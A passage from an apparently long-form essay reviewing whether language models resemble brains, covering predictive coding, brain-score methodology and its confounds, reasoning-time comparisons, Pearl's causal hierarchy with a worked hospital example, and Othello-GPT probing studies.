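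They also failed to reproduce a result from *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), which reported, from scans of 304 people, that information about future words improved predictions of their brain activity. In the faster recordings, adding the next word improved predictions only once the listener had heard it, while adding earlier words improved them throughout. A defender can answer that the brain may represent an expected word differently from a heard one, but would then have to specify the difference so that others could test for it.

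Another argument that brains learn by prediction is that features from models that predict words well also predict brain activity well. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared 97 sets of features from various language programs with brain scans of five people listening to stories. How well a set predicted brain activity had a correlation of 0.85 with how well it predicted the next word. But it also had a correlation of 0.86 with how useful the set was for other language tasks in general, and of 0.78 with how useful it was for translating English into German. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so the correlation with translation does not show that they were translating. The simpler explanation is that predicting text is one of several ways to discover features that are useful for language in general.

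None of these critics denies that people predict. Heilbron worked on both the 2026 study and the audiobook one, and Schönmann and colleagues accept the evidence from responses after a word. Antonello (2026), commenting on their work in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls for experiments that intervene in the process, because fitting equations to recordings can't establish causes.

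In May 2026 Scientific American reported that the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, seemed to predict the meaning of upcoming words in seven surgical patients under general anaesthesia. The apparent predictions might again come from correlations between words. If they are real, they are even clearer evidence than the retina that prediction can occur without reasoning, since the patients were unconscious and presumably not thinking about what they heard.

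### How an error changes a connection

Even if brains predict constantly, they might use their prediction errors differently from a language model, which learns from them by backpropagation. Suppose a chain has two connections, with strengths of 2 and 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 after the first connection and 6 after the second. If the right output was 5, the error is 1. The correction for the second connection is the error times the signal that reached it, 1 × 2 = 2. The correction for the first is the error times the strength of the second connection times the input, 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Subtracting a tenth of each correction lowers the first strength to 1.7 and the second to 2.8, which changes the output to 4.76.

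The calculation for the first connection depends on the strength of the second. A computer can look that up, but a synapse has no known way to detect the strength of another synapse further along, and axons normally carry spikes in only one direction. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, raised this kind of objection in 1989.

Theorists have since proposed several ways around this problem. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through separate connections with fixed random strengths, and the forward connections adjusted until the random feedback became useful. The method works on simple tasks, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it and several related methods did much worse than backpropagation on difficult image recognition.

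Another proposal uses predictive processing. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a network that passes predictions in one direction and errors in the other can closely approximate backpropagation, even though each connection changes based only on activity at its two ends. Other theorists point to the shape of pyramidal cells in the cortex, which receive many signals from the senses near the cell body and many from higher brain areas on distant branches. A mismatch between the two could serve as the error signal.

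These models show that something like backpropagation is possible in living tissue, which weakens the claim that brains and networks must learn differently. But no experiment has established that the cortex uses any of them, so it is too early to say that brains and language models learn in the same way. Antonello calls how the brain learns perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience.

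### The words a child hears

The amount of experience needed is easier to compare. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate that an English-speaking child is exposed to at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. This gap is far larger than the one Sripada found embarrassing.

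Models also differ from people in how they predict. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted more accurately how long people spend reading each word. Since then, models that are better at predicting text have been worse at predicting reading times. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model gives a high probability to "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. A model can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, when a reader would have forgotten it. People stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, but models have only slight difficulty. Oh and Linzen attribute these differences to the models' huge training sets and superior memory. Better prediction has therefore made models predict less like people, but this leaves open how it has affected their reasoning.

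Models can learn much of grammar from far less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits entrants to at most 100 million words, about 40% of them from speech to children or texts written for children. One of its tests checks whether a model rates a sentence such as "The dogs near the gate bark" as more probable than "The dogs near the gate barks". According to the organisers, the winning entries in the first round, in 2023, did better than models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to order the training text by difficulty, as a child might meet it, mostly failed to improve the models.

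These results undermine the claim that statistical learning always needs an inhuman amount of text. They give less support to the view that children learn by predicting the next word, because the 2023 winners learned by filling in missing words with the text on both sides in view, and they went over the same text many times. The tests also cover only a small part of what a twelve-year-old can do. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that the remaining dispute is about efficiency and no longer about whether such learning is possible in principle. The gap in efficiency is weak evidence either way about whether machines reason, since someone who needs a thousand lessons to learn algebra can still end up knowing it.

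### Learning after training

Brains also keep learning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, lists biological learning over seconds, hours, years and, counting evolution, millennia. It gives language models only two time scales: a long pre-training, and use, during which the weights don't change.

Developers could keep training a model on new material, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to do the first sums. Brains are much better at protecting old memories. On one influential theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, often during sleep, so that the cortex can gradually integrate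 them with older memories.

This is a real difference, but it matters to the dispute only if reasoning depends on it. The case of Henry Molaison suggests that much of reasoning doesn't. In 1953 a surgeon removed a large part of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, where the average is 100. He could evidently solve problems without permanently storing new facts. The parallel with a language model is imperfect, because his synapses continued to change and he could still learn skills such as tracing a star in a mirror. A model with fixed weights can use new information in its prompt, as Gemma did with the rule about crayons, but it loses the information when the text is gone. That is a serious handicap in a research project lasting months, but much less of one in a single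 proof.

### Theories and predictions

Some critics reject the comparison because they doubt that prediction is central to human thought. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that human cognition is, in important instances, theorising. A system that learns from data follows what the data support, but people can also hold a belief that goes beyond the data and use it to decide what new data to collect. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch belief-data asymmetry.

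Their example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900 most attempts had failed, and a forecaster who extrapolated from them would have expected more failures. The Wright brothers had ideas about what a flying machine needed. When published figures for lift didn't fit their glider's performance, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings themselves.

Felin and Holweg are right that extrapolating from a record is different from devising an experiment. But their inference from how a model learns to what it can do is weak, because a training goal doesn't fully describe the resulting model. Gomes and Shyam likewise describe next-token prediction as a way of acquiring language that implies nothing about how the language is used, and they point out that a model's loss is a poor guide to its scores on reasoning tests.

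The same reply applies to people. If predictive processing is correct, the Wrights devised their theory with brains that had learned by predicting, so such learning can produce the ability to theorise. Even if predictive processing is wrong and people theorise by some other means, models might still have learned to theorise from text.

Felin and Holweg's point about collecting new data still holds despite this reply, at least for pre-training. A model in pre-training doesn't choose what to read and can't try anything out. In reinforcement learning it makes attempts and receives scores, though developers usually choose the problems. A finished model with access to a computer can also write a program to test a guess and then use the result. Such a test produces data that were not in the training text, but the model could be running it because it has a causal theory or because it has a habit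 of copying how programmers work.

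## Whether models and brains are alike inside

Researchers can compare the results of learning in brains and models, whatever rule the brain uses to learn. They give a person and a language model the same text, record the activity inside each, and measure how well the model's activity predicts the person's. They call the result a brain score. People who claim that models reason because they work like brains would hope for high scores, and in 2021 some models seemed to have nearly perfect ones.

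### Computing a brain score

Many of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In one widely used set of recordings, people read short passages one sentence at a time, and the scanner took an image after each sentence. Researchers then compute the score in four steps:

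1. They run the model on the same sentences and save the numbers from one of its layers. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, gives 1,600 numbers per sentence.
2. For each voxel, they use most of the sentences to fit weights that turn the model's numbers into a prediction of the voxel's activity.
3. They apply those weights to the remaining sentences and calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.
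4. They divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach with such noisy recordings.

With 1,600 weights and only about 300 sentences, a weighted sum can reproduce the training data exactly, including the noise. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(y − w·x)² + λΣw²

Here y is the voxel's activity for a sentence, x is the model's list of numbers, and w is the list of weights. The left-hand sum is the prediction error over the training sentences. The right-hand sum penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The regression therefore uses a number from the model only if doing so reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

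The final percentage is relative to the noise ceiling, which researchers can estimate from how well other people's recordings predict one person's. For the passages, one estimate was 0.32, so a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the recordings would score 0.24 / 0.32 = 75%. A score of 100% would mean a correlation of only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

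### The high scores of 2021

That estimate comes from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 models with three sets of recordings: the fMRI images of people reading passages, recordings from electrodes on the brains of people reading single sentences, and fMRI images of people listening to stories. GPT-2 XL scored close to 100% on the passages and the electrode recordings, and 32% on the stories.

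Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks showed no such correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. One of those other tasks, the closest of them to reasoning, was judging whether one sentence follows from another. So the results gave no sign that models with more brain-like activity were better at drawing conclusions.

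GPT-2 XL's score before training should have caused more worry. With random weights, the model still scored about 51% on average. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the Transformer's design might already resemble the brain's. But a network with random weights can't write a sentence or solve a problem, so a system can evidently get about half of a perfect score without any ability relevant here.

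### Sentences from the same passage

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles reanalysed the same recordings, first in a preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), and then in a published paper, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Idan Blank, one of the group, had also worked on the 2021 study.

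They found that the earlier study had assigned sentences to training and testing at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. This is a problem because brain activity changes slowly, and fMRI images taken a few seconds apart look similar partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If three sentences of a passage are in the training data, the regression can predict activity for the fourth just by detecting that it comes from the same passage. A language model's activity makes this easy because it tends to be similar for neighbouring sentences.

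To find out how much this mattered, the group built a dummy model with no information about language. It gave similar numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. With random splits, the dummy predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. It accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passage recordings, over 50% in the electrode recordings, and nearly all of it in the story recordings.

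When the researchers held out whole passages for testing, the dummy's score fell to zero, as they had designed it to. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed above the dummy's. The researchers then looked for simpler explanations of what remained. For the passages, they combined sentence position, word rate and a set of static word vectors called GloVe. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. These features accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% of it in the electrode recordings and nearly all of it in the stories.

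The absolute amounts were small. In Feghhi and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the passages, GPT-2 XL accounted for about 3.4% of the variation in held-out recordings. Sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors together accounted for 3.2%. Adding GPT-2 XL and two further features, for word senses and grammar, raised that total to 3.8%.

They also explained the surprising success of the untrained network. GPT-2 XL adds a vector for each token's position to its input, which gives sentences at the same place in a passage similar activity even when the vectors are random. The function inside each artificial neuron also turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero, so adding up the activity over all the tokens in a sentence gives larger totals for longer sentences. The untrained network's activity therefore reflected each sentence's length and position.

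The link with next-word prediction also disappeared among models that take context into account. The correlation in these recordings had depended on splitting the data randomly, or on including static word vectors, which predict both words and brain activity less well.

Hadidi and colleagues caution that "position" may partly stand for something linguistic, because activity at many of the electrodes rises from word to word as a person builds up the meaning of a sentence. Their conclusions also apply only to these three sets of recordings. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found random splits in only one. Larger studies with longer stories often find that models that predict text better have higher brain scores, as Antonello and Huth did. The reanalysis leaves good evidence of some match between models and brains, but removes the best-known evidence that the match is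 nearly complete.

### A text model in the auditory cortex

A much larger test, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, May 2026), used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The recordings were in nine sections, and the researchers avoided the problem with random splits by always testing on a whole section that they had left out of the fitting. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words.

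The model predicted activity in much the same areas in all three languages, so the match isn't specific to one language or group of listeners. But the correlations were small. The highest average across any of the brain's large-scale networks was 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14% of the variation. These averages cover wide areas and weren't divided by a noise ceiling, so we can't compare them directly with the percentages from 2021.

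FastText, a set of static word vectors, did as well as BERT's last layer or slightly better. A fixed table of word meanings cannot reason, or even read a sentence, so this result is a serious problem for treating a brain score as evidence of reasoning. In 46 of 416 brain regions in the English data, the last layer did contain some useful information that BERT's own input vectors lacked. The comparison also put BERT at some disadvantage, because the researchers gave it only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average, and the story's grammar is simple. Context might matter more in a harder text.

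If a model processed language in the same order as the brain, its early layers should best match areas that handle sound, and its later layers should best match areas that handle meaning. Yang and colleagues found no such progression that held across the three languages, even though the model's activity changed steadily from layer to layer. GPT-2 showed none either. Yang and colleagues suggest that the scores depend largely on information about word meanings that the model keeps through all its layers.

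The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the ears, even though BERT processes only text. A text model may be able to predict activity there because spelling roughly records sound and longer words usually take longer to say. In 2024 Subba Reddy Oota, Mariya Toneva and colleagues removed simple properties such as the number of letters from the activity of text models. The models then predicted early sensory areas less well, but they still predicted areas that process language at later stages. Speech models still predicted early auditory areas after such removals, but lost their ability to predict the later ones. So a good score in the auditory cortex doesn't show that a text model hears, though letter counts can't explain everything that text models predict.

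Toneva's essay in The Transmitter, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, starts from the fact that engineers did not build AI models to explain the brain. It describes "brain-tuning", in which researchers train a model further on recordings of brain activity so that its activity becomes more like the brain's. Brain-tuning would have little point if ordinary training already produced a close copy of the brain's methods.

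### Asking for more than prediction

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, May 2026) set four requirements for saying that a model and a brain are aligned. First, the model must predict brain activity better than a set of control features, which included random numbers and the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the words. Second, the model's pattern of resemblance to different parts of the brain must look like the pattern found between two brains. Third, removing a particular kind of information from the model must worsen the predictions expected to depend on it. Fourth, the match between model and brain must come reasonably close to the match between two brains.

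None of the 146 final comparisons met any of the requirements. But only 35 of the 414 tests of prediction produced even a positive correlation before Jia compared them with the controls, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain. A test that rarely detects the ordinary effect can't tell us much about whether a deeper one is present. Also, 378 of the 414 tests came from a single collection of recordings.

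Jia tested whether the method could detect real structure. Comparisons between brain recordings passed all nine checks in one dataset but none in another, the podcast recordings that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Jia doesn't claim that models can never align with brains. The study is more useful for its standards than as evidence that models and brains differ.

Other work suggests that the match is real but limited. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and fMRI recordings held up when the analysis used far fewer dimensions or new measures of similarity. This makes it less likely that the correlations appeared only because there are so many numbers in a model to choose from.

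### Who brought what to whom

Most of these experiments use ordinary stories, in which readers can get much of the meaning from the words alone. For *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote sentences that can share most of their words but differ in meaning. "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" has nearly the same words as a sentence in which the director brings it to the cameraman, but a different person ends up with the equipment. Keeping track of who did what to whom is a basic part of reasoning about a situation.

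Thirty people read 108 such sentences in a scanner. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain's responses were and how similar the model's activity was, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. Unlike regression, this method has no fitted weights that could make a poor match look better.

The most telling comparison covered 918 pairs of sentences with many words in common. Within the brain's language areas, the results were:

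| Way of representing a sentence | Correlation with brain similarities |
|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | −0.204 |
| Five Transformers, averaged | −0.045 |
| Separate vectors for each role, such as doer and receiver | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that pairs more alike for the model tended to be less alike in the brain. The Transformers did better than a bag of words but treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that Transformers do not combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

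That conclusion is reasonable for the particular numbers the researchers took from the models, but it doesn't follow that the models misunderstand the sentences. The researchers also had 502 people rate online how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning. They asked GPT-4 for its own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.838 with the human ones for the pairs with shared words, higher than any other method they tried. The role-based representation that best matched the brain also relied on GPT-4 to work out the roles. GPT-4 therefore clearly had the information about who did what, wherever in the model it was stored.

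For these pairs, the human ratings had almost no correlation with the brain similarities, and a lower one than the role-based model had. Fodor and colleagues call this surprising. If people's own judgments of meaning hardly match the brain recordings, a model's failure to match the recordings is weak evidence that it has the meaning wrong.

### Predicting the model from the brain

A brain score tests whether a model's activity predicts the brain's, but not the reverse. Suppose one file lists people's heights, weights and telephone numbers, and another lists only their heights. The longer file predicts the shorter one perfectly, but you can't work out the telephone numbers from the heights. Similarly, a model could predict brain activity well even if most of the model's own activity had no counterpart in the brain.

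Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Toronto tested this with vision, using networks trained to recognise objects and recordings from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in a late stage of object recognition. The usual method predicts the neurons' activity from the activity of the network's units. Muzellec and Kar also predicted the units' activity from that of the neurons, and called the result reverse predictivity.

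The networks predicted the neurons much better than the neurons predicted the networks. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Researchers can record only a small sample of a monkey's neurons, but that alone doesn't explain why the neurons predicted the networks less well. If the sample were simply too small to predict anything well, one monkey's neurons should also have done badly at predicting the other's.

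The experiment shows that a network can score high in the usual direction even if a large part of it is unlike the brain, so a network that predicts 90% of the brain's activity isn't necessarily 90% like the brain. The networks tested were vision networks, for which the case for a likeness to brains has been strongest, and the experiment doesn't show that language models have the same asymmetry.

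### The language network and the multiple-demand network

The dispute about reasoning also depends on which part of the brain a model resembles. Schrimpf and colleagues measured their scores in the language network, a set of areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, who worked on that study, leads a group that locates the network in each person by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads strings of made-up words. The network responds strongly to spoken and written language and very little to arithmetic or logic puzzles.

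Hard problems instead engage the multiple-demand network, which the neuroscientist John Duncan named because it takes part in many kinds of demanding task. Its areas lie in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain and generally become more active as a task gets harder. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, lists induction, mathematics and solving new problems among the tasks that engage it.

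Studies of brain damage provide stronger evidence than scans, because an area can be active during a task without being needed for it. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve both. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues reported that damage to the multiple-demand network predicted how much patients' ability to solve new problems had declined, while damage to the language network did not. Arthur cites further evidence from 2026 that people with aphasia can still reason logically.

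In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this separation to machines. They distinguished formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning and knowledge. They argued that models had largely mastered formal competence but were unreliable at functional competence. Models have since become far better at mathematics and programming, so their assessment of functional competence is out of date. The distinction still holds, because someone can write grammatical sentences that contain bad arguments.

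The best-studied match between models and brains is with the language network, and people can lose much of that network and still reason. This considerably weakens the positive version of the argument, which holds that likeness to the brain shows that machines reason. A model's resemblance to the language network doesn't show that it reasons the way people do.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found a further sign of this in 2025 by following models through training. Arthur reports that the match with the language network mainly tracked how well a model handled formal linguistic rules, and tracked its world knowledge and reasoning less. If brain scores tracked reasoning, they should have kept rising as reasoning improved.

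This doesn't show that models lack anything like the multiple-demand network. A single model might use some of its parts mainly for grammar and others mainly for problem-solving, and Transformers have no anatomical boundary to make the division obvious. Researchers have spent much less effort comparing models with this network. Xiao, Du and Lin wrote in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (June 2026) that the relation between language models and the brain mechanisms behind higher thought was still "insufficiently characterized".

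### How long people and models think

Without good recordings of brains working on reasoning problems, some researchers compare how long people take to solve a problem with the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought. People take longer over problems they find hard, and a model can write a longer chain of thought. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues made this comparison across seven kinds of reasoning task and found that problems that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens.

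Arthur repeated the comparison in September 2026 with abduction, which is reasoning to the best explanation. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. People had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance. The intended answer is that his phone rang.

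Arthur chose abduction because the form of a logic problem can reveal how hard it is. For example, "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is an easy pattern, while syllogisms with "some" and "not" are often harder. A model could learn to write more tokens whenever it saw a hard-looking pattern, without doing more real work. The short stories lack such obvious signs of difficulty.

In the study, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 problems. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing response times with token counts. For seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which Arthur included as a non-reasoning model and told to think step by step, reached 0.20. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.33, but the difference could be due to chance.

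Averaging a model's token counts over many runs could make them match people's times more closely. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, averaging raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. People's times are also averaged over many participants, so this comparison is fairer than one based on a single run.

People and models tended to fail on the same problems too. People got 82.5% right on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning, not just recalling answers to problems that have been public for years. But an almost even split among people may mean that the problem is ambiguous or that the official answer is wrong. Ambiguous stories would slow down almost any system that compares the two explanations, and would also lead people and models to give answers marked wrong on the same problems.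 Arthur doesn't separate unclear problems from clear ones that are hard.

Even if every problem were clear, similar effort wouldn't imply a similar method. A child doing long multiplication and a calculator program that uses repeated addition both need more steps for larger numbers. Ivan Vankov and colleagues made this sort of objection to the 2025 study, and their title described its findings as correlations without causation. Arthur accepts that reporting a match in effort isn't making a claim about mechanism, and suggests that the match might reflect constraints that both systems face.

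Token counts are also an uncertain measure of effort, because models can sometimes benefit from meaningless filler tokens, and what they write may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Still, the number of tokens varied with how hard the story was for people, beyond what length could account for, so the models were responding to something about the difficulty of finding an explanation. That is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model gives every question the same superficial treatment.

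### What a clean match would show

To do the experiment properly for reasoning, researchers would record the multiple-demand network while people solved logic problems, hold out whole problems for testing, and remove the effects of length, position and time spent. Suppose a model's activity still predicted the recordings up to the noise ceiling, and far better than any table of word vectors did.

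That result would be important because the model would have to contain information about the problems that the human brain also represents, in a form that a weighted sum could extract. If the information included, say, which premises had been used and which conclusion was still to be reached, it would be hard to argue that the model registered only the wording. The match would also be unlikely unless the model represented the problem's structure, so by the odds rule it would count as real evidence.

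Such a result would not show that the model and the brain solve the problem in the same way. Guest and Martin warn that this inference reverses the conditional. The result also would not show that the model uses the information, because a weighted sum can find a signal that plays no part in producing the answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the model's conclusions changed, as Sripada's laboratory did by interfering with Gemma's pathways.

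The model that fits best can even be the wrong one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a test of twenty vision networks, fitted to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers generated artificial judgments from each network in turn, then fitted all twenty networks to them with adjustable weights, as in a brain score. The network that had produced the judgments fitted them best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments. Finding the right model of the brain is harder, because the brain is unlikely to be an exact copy of any candidate.

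For language, researchers also lack an agreed standard for success. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) contrasts this with vision, where neuroscientists already knew the rough order of the processing stages and could check whether a network's layers followed it. The stages of language processing in the brain are much less clear, so researchers cannot tell from a high score whether a model and the brain share a mechanism or only correlate superficially.

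A low score would be just as inconclusive. It could mean that the recordings were too noisy, that the researchers had looked at the wrong layer, or that the model solved the problem by a method people don't use. In that last case the model would be unlike a brain, but its method might still be good.

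## Causal world models

Critics of the "brains are just filters" argument often reply that people know how the world works, while a pattern extractor learns only which things occur together. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but people know that pushing the needle down won't cause one. A system without causal knowledge could predict the storm from the reading and still be wrong about what pushing the needle would do. If reasoning about the world depends on causal knowledge, brains and language models could differ in kind even though both extract patterns.

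Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, is the best-known advocate of this view. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, quotes Pearl's remark that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". Bishop goes further, arguing that no computer understands anything and that causal reasoning wouldn't change this. The survey *World Models* (June 2026) still lists limited causal reasoning among the weaknesses of language models, and adds that living organisms routinely reason about causes.

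### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives the usual notation:

- Seeing, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that we observe x?
- Doing, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if we step in and set x?
- Imagining, P(yₓ | x′, y′): how likely is it that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened in fact?

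Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them with a severe form of a disease. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rates are:

| | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both severe and mild cases. But 400 of the 500 treated patients are severe cases, so only 200 + 90 = 290 of the 500 recover, or 58%. Most of the 500 untreated patients are mild cases, and 40 + 320 = 360 of the 500 recover, or 72%. Someone who compared only these two totals would think the drug does harm.

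To work out what would happen if everyone took the drug, we have to use the proportions of severe and mild cases in the whole hospital:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.70

If nobody took it, the figure would be (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60.

This calculation assumes that severity affects who gets the drug and that the drug doesn't affect severity, which the records alone can't confirm. If the doctors had recorded severity after treatment, and the drug made the disease worse, the same records would imply a 58% recovery rate if everyone got the drug and 72% if nobody did. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2022, the causal hierarchy theorem. As *RAudit* (2026) summarises it, data from seeing can't answer questions about doing, and data from doing can't answer questions about imagining. Adding causal assumptions can sometimes make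 those questions answerable.

At the third level, the question is whether a severe patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Even a perfect trial shows only that 50 in 100 such patients recover with the drug and 40 in 100 without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the 40 who would recover without it are among the 50 who would recover with it, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 40/50, or 80%. But the drug might instead cure 50 people who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of 40 others. The trial results would be the same, but the chance that she would have recovered anyway would be zero.

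### What text contains

The theorem would count heavily against language models if their training text contained only observations, but the text also describes interventions. It includes clinical trial reports ("We gave the drug to half the patients at random"), repair manuals and accounts of cooking mistakes. It also contains assumptions that the hospital records lack, such as that doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients.

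Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that text reflects the world because the people who write it live in the world. They were asking whether a model's internal states can be about anything, but the point also applies to causes. People learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly too, though Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on indirect routes is a substantial difference.

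A model could still repeat causal statements without being able to work out new ones. Matej Zečević and colleagues called such systems "causal parrots" in 2023. Researchers can test for this by asking about situations that the model has to work out from a description. On *METER*, a test of this kind from April 2026, people averaged 95.8% at discovering causes, 92.8% on interventions and 91.0% on counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened. Ordinary instruction-following models competed with reasoning models at discovering causes but fell behind them on the harder levels.

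The sceptical paper *What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) accepts that reasoning models have narrowed the gap, but attributes this to their getting better at completing causal-sounding text. It cites experiments in which performance dropped sharply when researchers renamed variables or used unfamiliar arrangements of causes. Other people ran those experiments, and humans also reason less well about unfamiliar content. It is hard to tell from scores alone how a model produces its answers, so some researchers have looked inside models trained on worlds simple enough to describe completely.

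### A board inside the network

Another reply to the causal objection is that a model may have to learn the structure behind its data to predict them well. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can alter many squares, and a disc may change colour several times in a game.

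The researchers trained a small eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "E3" and "D6". They didn't give it the rules or tell it that the squares form a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

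In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers usually set two conditions for calling an internal state a representation. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. Li and colleagues tested both conditions to find out whether the network kept track of the board.

To test whether Othello-GPT held information about the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the numbers inside the model. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly a quarter of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the probe alone can't explain the low error rate.

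To test whether the network used its representation of the board, the researchers adjusted its internal numbers partway through a calculation until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network could hardly have predicted moves on these boards so accurately by remembering past games.

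*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing a bird outside the window call out legal moves, then finding that the bird has arranged seeds to match the board. The intervention is like moving a seed and hearing the calls change.

Simpler probes that only take weighted sums had failed, with error rates above 20%. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that these probes work if they classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and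 recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

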